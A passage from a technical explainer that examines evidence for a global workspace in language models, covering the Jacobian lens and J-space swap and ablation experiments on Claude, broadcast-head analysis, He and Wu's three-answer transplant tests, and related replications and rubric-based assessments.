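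The probe is also inconclusive, because a classifier that separates two sets of prompts may have learned some other difference between them. Its readings also predicted the models' answers only weakly, with a correlation of 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. The patch worked in Qwen3-14B, where the correlation was lower, so the correlation would have been a poor guide to which state could change the answer.

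### What a fair sample of tasks would require

If researchers could draw tasks at random from an agreed population, they could use ordinary statistics to generalise from them. If a piece of content proved usable in all n tasks drawn, they could be 95% confident that it was usable in at least 0.05^(1/n) of the population. This lower bound is 5% for one task, 81% for 14 tasks and 95% for 59.

A fair sample of tasks would need to use the content in different ways, such as reporting it, reasoning from it, classifying with it and acting on it. Each task should come in several wordings and answer formats. The unmodified model should be able to do every task, and each should require the content, since otherwise a failure wouldn't show whether the content was available. Researchers would also need control tasks that don't require the content, to detect general damage to the model.

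Researchers should choose the tasks and predict the results before running the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues built six of their fourteen tasks for the paper, and the questions with an unstated intermediate step came from another of its experiments. They suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. This definition is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it can't count the survival of automatic tasks as evidence for the theory, because those tasks would survive by definition.

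Nobody has agreed on a population of tasks, partly because global workspace theory doesn't specify one. It is also unclear how to count tasks, since naming an author and naming a currency could be two tasks or two versions of one. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits might help decide, because they overlapped noticeably only for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. But their circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped heavily even for unrelated tasks, so the count would depend on whether circuits are compared by neurons or by heads and MLPs.

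Researchers would also have to decide how much weight to give each task. At most positions in ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues' ablation changed the model's predictions much less than it did on the questions with an unstated step. The J-space would therefore look much less important in a sample weighted by how often a model does each task than in a sample of reasoning problems.

A globally available representation can also be used in tasks that were not chosen in advance, so no fixed list of tasks can fully test for global availability. Researchers could get closer by identifying the representation first and then asking people who have not seen the results to invent new tasks for it.

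## Measuring broadcast in Claude: the J-space experiments

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find the J-space directions they swapped and removed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they also used these directions to test how many functions can share one representation and how attention heads carry it between positions.

### The Jacobian lens

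Suppose we slightly change the state h at position t after layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states at t and at every later position t′. The J-lens measures the average size and direction of this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over all source positions, and over all positions from the source onward:

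J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the matrix W_U that turns a state into a score for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads a middle-layer state as if it were a final-layer state.

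On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the model uses the state in that context. Averaging over unrelated prompts mostly keeps the general tendency. Averaging over later positions includes effects that travel through attention, but the resulting average can't separate them from effects at the source position.

In the worked network, this average hides large differences between positions. The network has ten pairs of a source and a same-or-later position. Across these pairs, the rates at which the starting states affect the final ones add up to 60, so the average is 6. B accounts for 53 of the 60, although it contains nothing, and S accounts for only 4. The J-lens can therefore suggest what a state is likely to lead to, but not which positions exchanged information on a given input.

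Each token in the vocabulary has one J-lens vector per layer, a row of W_U · J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The nearest such sum to an activation is its J-space component, which explains at most 10% of the variance in any layer. Coherent words appear in the readout from about 38% to 92% of the way up the model, a range the researchers call the workspace layers.

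For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measured how much of the state lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and exchanged the two amounts. Claude then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

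### One vector, many functions

The main test of availability applies different functions to the same concept. The prompts are questions about France: its capital, the language most people speak there, the continent it is on, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" at every position across a band of middle layers, making the same change for every question. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

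They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four functions for each category and twelve swaps for each function. The answer that fitted the new concept came first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%. Success varied widely by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for number words.

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101, but a doubled swap may create a state the model never produces by itself. If a state has 3 units of "France" and 0 of "China", an ordinary swap changes these to 0 and 3, while a doubled swap changes them to −3 and 6. The result at ordinary strength is therefore a better guide to how the model normally uses the vectors.

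Most failures occurred where the original concept was weakly present along its J-lens vector. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions the J-lens doesn't find, so a failed swap doesn't show that the number was unavailable. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reasonably treats the overall result as evidence that several functions reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls their answers.

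The result for countries is strong, but all four functions involve recalling a fact and completing a sentence with it. Even if these were a random sample of tasks and every swap had worked, we could be 95% confident only that the representation was usable in at least 47% of tasks.

In its summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic also argues that all the functions must read the same representation. If each function had its own copy of "France", the argument goes, one edit could not have changed several answers.

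The swap experiment shows that different functions share a format for "France", which is a substantial finding, but they may still read different copies. The swap covered every position and many layers, so separate copies would all have changed together if they used the same direction. Researchers could test whether the functions read the same copy by swapping at only one position and checking which answers change.

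Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence that the J-space itself matters when they identified the concepts by another method. For 90 questions with an unstated step, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They then split each average into its J-space component, which typically explained 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect apparently depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

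### Finding heads that copy the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for broadcast up the layers at a single position by measuring how strongly the next MLP responds to different directions. In the workspace layers, it responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Its response to the output directions of individual neurons was close to the random level.

For broadcast between positions, they scored attention heads on two properties of the combined matrix W_OV = W_O · W_V, which determines what a head copies:

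- **Gain** is the average length of W_OV · v over J-lens vectors v of length 1, divided by the same average for random directions. A gain of 3 means that the head passes on J-lens vectors three times as strongly as random ones.
- **Label preservation** measures whether the vectors remain distinguishable. For each vector, the researchers compute the head's output and rank all the vectors by how closely they point in the same direction as that output. The score is 1 if the original vector ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. They average these scores and compare the result with the same measure for random directions.

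A head that turned "France" into "China" could have high gain, but its label preservation would be poor. A head that copied everything equally well would not count as preserving labels, because it would do just as well on random directions.

The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers on each measure, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". They then repeated the selection using the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. They also repeated it using directions from MLP neurons and from sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many separate features).

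The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the heads selected for any of these other sets. The rotation control rules out the possibility that any vectors with the same geometry would have equally good heads.

In a separate analysis of the weights, J-space directions connected more strongly to the matrices that determine what heads copy than to those that determine where they attend. So the J-space seems to contribute more to the content that heads move between positions than to the selection of those positions.

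### Removing the broadcast heads

Gurnee and colleagues set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every position. For comparison, they did the same to five random sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
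| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | Slightly higher than in the intact model |
| Loss of experiential language, as a share of the loss from ablating the J-space | About a third | Almost none |

In the third test, the researchers told Claude that they might have put a thought into its activations and asked what the thought was. They added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the states at the user's tokens. In the fourth, they asked Claude to describe its experiences and had another model grade how experiential the language was.

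The injection test is the best evidence here of flow between positions. The concept enters at the user's tokens and Claude reports it later, so the information has to move from one position to another. Without the broadcast heads, most of the reports disappeared, so the remaining heads could not make up for the loss.

But the test is partly circular. The researchers chose these heads because their weights copy J-lens vectors well, then tested whether removing them stops the model from using a J-lens vector. The fall in the first row is even less surprising, since the J-lens also defines the outcome. The loss of experiential language is less circular evidence, though it doesn't show what information the heads moved.

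Gain and label preservation also depend only on the model's fixed matrices, so neither includes the attention weights or how much of a J-lens vector the source state contains. In layer 1 of the worked network, the gain is 2 for every position, but M copies the value at S, while E gives S a weight of 0 and so copies nothing from it. A head in Claude could likewise have a high gain but put most of its attention weight on a sink.

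A broadcast head might also attend mostly to its own position. Zeroing its output would then remove something useful without interrupting much flow between positions. An attention knockout could distinguish this from broadcast by blocking only the connections from the tokens with the injected concept to the tokens where Claude reports it. Matching the random heads to the broadcast heads by output size would also help, since removing larger outputs tends to disrupt later layers more.

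The small change in next-token predictions is ambiguous too. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the heads act on the contents of the J-space rather than directly on the output. This fits their finding that most ordinary text prediction doesn't need the J-space. But other heads could have carried copies of the same content, or later components could have compensated. The most likely token can also stay the same even when its probability has fallen a lot. Removing more heads together, or holding later heads at their original values, would help distinguish these explanations.

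The J-lens also has no single vector for a concept that takes more than one token, so "blackmail" appears in the readout only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, which has a template for each of about 12,700 common words. Each template is the average of the model's states just before that word. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first fragments did not have this effect.

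So Claude can use some concepts flexibly even though the J-lens cannot represent them properly. The search for broadcast heads used only J-lens vectors and may have missed heads that carry such concepts.

### Ignition, capacity and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache accept the central claim. They hold that a machine is conscious if it makes information globally available and can monitor itself, and they think the J-space meets the first condition and shows early signs of the second. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it turns the workspace hypothesis into a mechanism that researchers can test. Their exchanges with Anthropic began while the experiments were under way, and several of their doubts led to new experiments.

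Their first doubt was about ignition. In their theory, information enters the workspace suddenly, and either fully or not at all. A faint stimulus produces brief activity in specialised parts of the brain, but a slightly stronger one sets off sustained activity across much of it. An early draft of the research showed that the J-space holds a limited amount of content, but not that content enters it in this way.

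Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving Claude ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the state at that position changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way up the model, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Near the threshold, most individual runs favoured one country instead of settling halfway.

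This resembles ignition, but it is not specific to the J-space. The part of the activation outside the J-space also switched, though somewhat later and less sharply. Ignition is supposed to involve both settling on one interpretation and spreading it to other positions. The researchers showed only the first, because they measured only the position that contained the mixture.

The second doubt was about capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the vectors were different words for the same idea, and later experiments supported them. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present in the readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the readout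 after Claude had read only the first few, apparently because the J-space was representing the category.

Claude could also think about two concepts at once while copying an unrelated sentence. When it had to think about a concept and an arithmetic problem, the two rarely appeared at the same token. Where one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired different prompts. The arithmetic answer reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the arithmetic to do. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

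Their doubt about recurrence remains. Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace even without input, whereas a transformer only responds to what it receives. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve the stored state from any earlier position, while human working memory fades within seconds. This difference matters more for cross-position flow, because content in a transformer can remain available without staying active at later positions.

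### Links across longer gaps

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting tests they use on people. One is trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another that follows after a gap. Learning can occur without awareness if the stimuli overlap in time, but learning across a gap of a second or two seems to require conscious access.

Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, suggested an equivalent for Claude. The model receives sequences whose first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, for which Dehaene and Naccache give no figures, ablating the J-space impaired the prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

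If this holds up, it would be fairly direct evidence that information depends on the J-space to get from one position to a distant one. But longer gaps may make the task harder, in which case many kinds of damage would have a larger effect there. Ablating random directions by the same amount would test this. The analogy with memory is also imperfect. A longer gap doesn't necessarily mean that the J-space has to hold the information for longer, because a head can attend from the last word to the first in one step, whatever the distance.

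Another of their suggestions produced a more complete result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

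Intervening equally strongly on another concept from the same category affected avoidance much less. Claude therefore uses the early representation to withhold an answer and the late one to produce it. These two uses of a concept differ more clearly than looking up a capital and looking up a currency do.

### Review and replications

Anthropic also published invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the research strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and the J-lens a useful but rough approximation to it.

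Nanda discusses an alternative explanation that also applies to the many-functions test. Claude might represent something like "Frenchness" and add it to a direction for "capital" to get "Paris", or to one for "currency" to get "franc". Swapping "France" for "China" would then change every answer, even though no separate process had looked anything up.

If this alternative were right, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the final answer should work about equally well at the same depth. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so Nanda thinks the alternative is unlikely. But the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the Qwen prompts, so the alternative may be correct in some cases.

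Qwen also shows how much the J-lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Some Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen, and Nanda and two collaborators found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in the readout at ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The finding is preliminary, but a similar concept could exist in Claude without its own J-lens vector.

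*J-Space* reproduces the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top token in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. This confirms that the J-lens can find an intermediate concept earlier than the logit lens in a small open model. It doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept, because the experiment didn't include a swap.

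A test on GPT-2 was less favourable to the J-lens, which ranked the model's top next-token prediction lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

However, the J-lens was also the worst of three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the steps leading to it. The GPT-2 test didn't involve finding or swapping intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no J-space. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more troubling because the lens is supposed to include effects on later positions.

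The first few positions may be part of the problem, perhaps because they dominate the average used to fit the lens, as B does in the worked network. Leaving out the first 32 when fitting the lens improved its average rank in the early layers of GPT-2 from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better. Gurnee and colleagues left out early positions in Claude and found no meaningful improvement.

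Researchers without access to Claude can investigate further in open models. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets people explore the readouts of a Qwen model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted lenses for eight models, and *jspace lenses* provides them for five. With these tools, researchers could remove a model's broadcast heads, or swap a concept at a single position and see how far the change spreads.

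## Transplant tests: does the receiver use a message or pass it on?

When Gurnee and colleagues removed Claude's broadcast heads, most of its reports of an injected concept disappeared, so the heads must have carried something those reports depended on. The part of a model that receives a message can combine it with information of its own to produce a new answer, which is called recombination, or pass on an answer that another part has already worked out, which is called relay. Global workspace theory describes recombination, because the receivers of a broadcast do their own work with its content.

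### Three answers instead of two

He and Wu give the example of a network with two modules, where the source has information about who holds each object and the receiver has information about where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?", but fails if researchers cut the connection between the modules. The source may have sent the holder's name, which the receiver then used to look up the location. Or, if the source also has access to the locations, it may have computed the answer and sent that. The receiver needs the message in both cases, so accuracy and ablation can't distinguish them.

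An ordinary patch also usually can't show whether the receiver uses a message or passes it on. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. We patch in a message from a donor input where Bill has the football and both people are in the same places as before. The patched network will answer "hospital" whether the message contained "Bill", which the receiver would use to look up his location, or "hospital", which it would pass on.

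He and Wu therefore change the receiver's facts in the donor input too, so that Bill is in the kitchen there. The transplanted message can then lead to three different answers:

| What the receiver does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own memory of where Bill is | Hospital |

They call "hospital" the hybrid answer, because it depends on one fact from each input.

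The worked network gives the same result if E starts with a value of its own and the output is E's final value, which is its starting value plus 2 × S. If S and E both start at 1, the output is 3. A donor run with S = 2 and E = 1 outputs 5. Transplanting its messages from S and M into the original run also gives 5, which fits both relay and recombination. A donor run with S = 2 and E = 4 outputs 8, but the transplant still gives 5, so E must have added the messages to its own value.

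### A model with only one channel

To rule out other routes, He and Wu built AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only who holds what, and another reads only who is where. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The modules go through four rounds for each token of the answer. In each round, they write messages that compete for influence, and the workspace sends every module the same weighted mixture of these messages. The workspace affects the output only through the receiver. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers, so it had to learn what the messages should contain and how to use them.

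Their protocol has four tests:

1. **Dependence.** Set everything the modules receive from the workspace to zero. Questions that need both memories should suffer, and questions that need only one should not.
2. **Content use.** Replace the source's message with the one it wrote on the donor input, and see which of the three answers comes out.
3. **Mechanism.** Check whether the message works by changing what the receiver looks up. Restoration keeps the transplanted message but gives the receiver back its original memory queries. Installation keeps the original message but gives the receiver the queries that the transplant produced.
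4. **Breadth.** Send one message to several receivers with different memories, and see whether each gives its own hybrid answer.

They first checked the content test on four small networks, two that could only relay a message and two built to recombine. All four answered every question and depended on their channel. After the transplant, the relay networks gave the donor's answer in all 2,048 cases, and the recombining networks gave the hybrid answer in all 2,048.

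The four main AFGW models correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed both memories. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69–78 percentage points, and on the other questions by at most 2.3 points. Missing information explains only part of the loss. The best possible guesser that saw only the receiver's memory would be right 46–53% of the time, but the models were right only 21–27% of the time with the workspace off. They had apparently come to rely on the workspace more than the task required.

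Transplanting a single message produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. After the transplant, the models gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7%.

Restoring the original queries brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases, so the changed queries were necessary for the transplant's effect. Installing the changed queries reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases, so they were also sufficient. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93–97% of the transplant's effect. The message therefore works like a search key that directs the receiver to Bill's record instead of Jeff's. When He and Wu installed queries from a donor in which a third person held the football, the models gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases.

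For the breadth test, He and Wu trained a version with one source and three receivers, which held information about people's locations, colours and access rights. One transplanted message made all three receivers give their hybrid answers at once in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without it. The receivers never all copied the donor's answers in the same trial. This is a real but narrow broadcast, because all three receivers do the same kind of lookup and He and Wu trained them to do it with messages from this source. The result therefore doesn't extend to tasks not fixed in advance.

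### Training decides who computes

The same architecture can learn either computation. He and Wu trained two models in which the source could read both memories. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models had intact records when tested on 512 questions:

| Measurement | Relay-trained model | Control |
|---|---|---|
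| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after a three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after a three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

Relaying and recombining differ only in the last two rows. Scrambling the records in a quarter of the training examples made four other models relay in most cases. With intact records, models still recombined even when their source could have computed the answer alone.

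Another pair of models did not use the broadcast. They had specialised modules, competition and a shared workspace, but a single module could read all the facts and did both lookups itself. Both models answered every question, and replacing the broadcast with a donor's in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 outputs. Their output stage did read the workspace directly, and blocking that connection made 405 answers wrong.

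### When a second route hides the first

AFGW's single channel makes the results easy to interpret, but real models have many redundant routes. He and Wu therefore added a second, learned connection between the two memory readers in two models. They set the workspace to zero in half of the training examples, so that the models could learn to manage with either route. The table gives results for 512 questions per model:

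| Measurement | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 364 | 363 |
| Correct with the workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Correct with workspace contents from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Correct with both routes set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Outputs that the transplant moved to the hybrid answer | 76 | 134 |
| Outputs that random changes of the same size moved there | 3 | 2 |

The transplant shows that the models use what the workspace contains. Restoration and installation both worked for 305 of the 309 outputs that the transplant changed. Zero-ablation reduces the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the models barely need the workspace.

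This is probably because the models learned during training to rely on the other route when the workspace is empty. A plausible but wrong message misleads them instead.

The comparison somewhat favors the transplant because He and Wu had trained the models to withstand this ablation. Filling the workspace with contents from another input reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, so a better ablation would also have revealed the dependence, but not what the receiver did with the content.

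The number of hybrid answers does not measure how much information each route carries. Transplanting three of the source's workspace messages instead of one moved more outputs to the hybrid answer (158 and 211). Transplanting the second route's messages moved 171 and 123 outputs. Restoring the receiver's queries undid nearly all of the second route's effect too, because both routes feed the same lookup. The mechanism test therefore shows where the receiver uses information, but not which route delivered it.

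When routes are redundant, a transplant can also miss one, just as single knockouts missed each route in the worked network. A failed transplant therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the content, though a successful one shows that it did.

### What carries over to pretrained transformers

He and Wu also ran the content and mechanism tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model. The user first asked who owned something, and the model answered with a name. The user then showed it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person it had just named. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 state at the name in the model's answer with the state from a run in which someone else was the owner.

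Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. The transplant changed 72 outputs, and restoring the answer position's original attention weights in layers 20–27 undid 71 of those changes. Installing only the changed weights reproduced 71 of them. When He and Wu restored the value vectors instead, they undid only 18 changes. The name therefore affected the output mainly by changing where the answer position attended, as in the "Ada Lovelace" example.

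But this experiment could not have detected relay. The name comes before the table, so the causal mask keeps the codes out of the name's state. The result shows that Qwen used that state, which is less than the same test shows in AFGW.

The model could also often get the owner's identity from somewhere other than the state at the name, presumably the earlier text. Replacing the keys and values at the name with averages in every layer reduced correct answers from 100 to 69. Researchers can't list every alternative route, because Qwen's 28 layers allow about 348 million between two positions ten places apart, counting only the positions visited. If an answer stays the same after a transplant, the model may not have used the message, or it may have received the original information by another route.

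To predict three different answers, researchers must also know what the source can contribute and what the receiver already has, in both inputs. He and Wu could choose suitable cases in advance because they had made up all the facts. This is much harder with ordinary knowledge. A state that represents "China" may already contain "Beijing", and nobody can give a complete list of the facts about China stored in the layers that read it.

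One solution is to put the facts in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, built 15 tasks in which any question makes sense for any text. They took the middle-layer state at the last position of a prompt that asked for a story's city, and inserted it into a prompt that asked a different question about a story set in Paris. The model answered "Paris", which combines the first prompt's question with the second prompt's story.

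The test covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the right answer kept more than 70% of its usual probability after the transplant. This is good evidence that recombination is common in pretrained models. However, the layers that read the transplanted state are at the same position as that state, so the question does not move between positions in this test.

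### Selective access in vision-language models

Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to models that process images and text in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. They showed 100 scenes to Qwen3-VL-8B and asked it about three objects in each, one at a time and without naming them. The model passed at a given layer if, for all three questions, the right object's name ranked above the other two in the readout just before the answer. A readout that ignored the question would always fail, because it would rank the same object first each time.

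The pass rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones, which Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. It rose much less when they replaced the scene with a grey image. So the readout depends on both the image and the question, but the object's name was also the answer, which any model that answers correctly has to favour eventually. One example avoids this problem. Huang and Wang used an image of a blue cup and a yellow book, and asked for the object on the left or the one on the right. "Blue" also became more readable when they asked about the left than when they asked about the right, although neither question was about colour.

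Huang and Wang found similar patterns in nine models. They set the boundaries of the workspace by hand, and for some models they relied partly on these same selection scores. In those models, a rise "within the workspace" is not independent evidence.

They also tested whether the models use the information. They showed Qwen a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the parts of the state related to Canada with those from a run with an Australian flag. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". With enough directions for each country, similar replacements changed most answers across seven tasks, including naming the currency, the continent and the internet domain.

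This has the same weakness as an ordinary patch. The donor run used the same question, so "Canberra" is both the donor's answer and the hybrid answer. Huang and Wang left out the names of capitals when they chose the directions, which helps, but directions for related words can overlap. They also edited every layer of the language part of the model, including late layers where the answer may already have formed. A donor run with a question about Australia's currency would separate the possibilities. The model would then answer "Ottawa" if it didn't use the transplant, "Australian dollar" if it relayed the donor's answer, and "Canberra" if it combined the transplanted country with its own question.

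The France–China swap in Claude avoids this problem because it takes nothing from a donor run. However, when Huang and Wang tried that simpler swap on the Canadian flag, it changed the model's answer about the country but not about the capital.

Their other measurements give more evidence of redundancy. Putting the country-related parts of the flag run into a run with a grey image restored the right capital in about 85% of cases. Only 15% of cases passed both this test and the reverse one, in which removing those parts from the flag run had to break the answer, so the rest of the state must often have contained enough information to answer correctly. In all three model families, larger models' answers depended on these parts less often. Huang and Wang acknowledge that they have not identified how the information reaches the processes that use it.

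A model may also fail to use a fact it can report. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, asked models about a scene's starting state and, in a separate prompt, about its state after two changes described in text. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right starting state in 100 of 160 cases, but got the final state wrong in 50 of those 100. Stating the starting state in the prompt fixed all 50. The larger 27B model got the final state wrong in only 11 of the 96 cases where it gave the right starting state. Because the prompts were separate, the models may not have worked out the starting state when asked only for the final one, so the failure could lie in forming the representation or in using it.

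### Assessment by rubric

Researchers can also assess a system from its design, without intervening on it. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, rated AI systems on six markers of a workspace: global availability, independent processes that read from it and write to it, selection of content, limited capacity, persistence, and control by goals. They scored each marker as absent, weak, partial or strong, and rated their confidence separately.

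Tait and colleagues gave the base models behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek the same ratings, which were partial for the first three markers, weak for capacity, and absent for persistence and goals. This is unsurprising, because they inferred the ratings mostly from the general design of transformers. They had no access to the models' internals and call this the limiting factor.

Systems that combine language models with an explicit workspace scored higher, and two received "strong" for every marker. One was an architecture that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed. The rubric reserves "strong" for signs that hold up under several kinds of test. A proposal can't be tested this way, so its rating can only describe the intended design.

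He and Wu's single-reader models have the modules, competition and broadcast that a design-based assessment looks for, but the modules do not use the content of the broadcast. The rubric's written criteria are stricter than the way Tait and colleagues applied them. For global availability, the criteria require that the workspace's contents affect at least two functions and that disrupting the workspace disrupts several. Running those tests would probably reveal that the broadcast is unused, but a model that merely relays answers could still pass.

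The rubric covers properties that a transplant doesn't measure, such as capacity and persistence. It also requires assessors to specify which state they regard as the workspace and which processes read it, and researchers need to know both to design a transplant. For base models, Tait and colleagues suggest that the workspace is the residual streams at all token positions, which every later layer reads. That is too broad for a transplant, because replacing all the streams would replace the receiver's own information along with the message.
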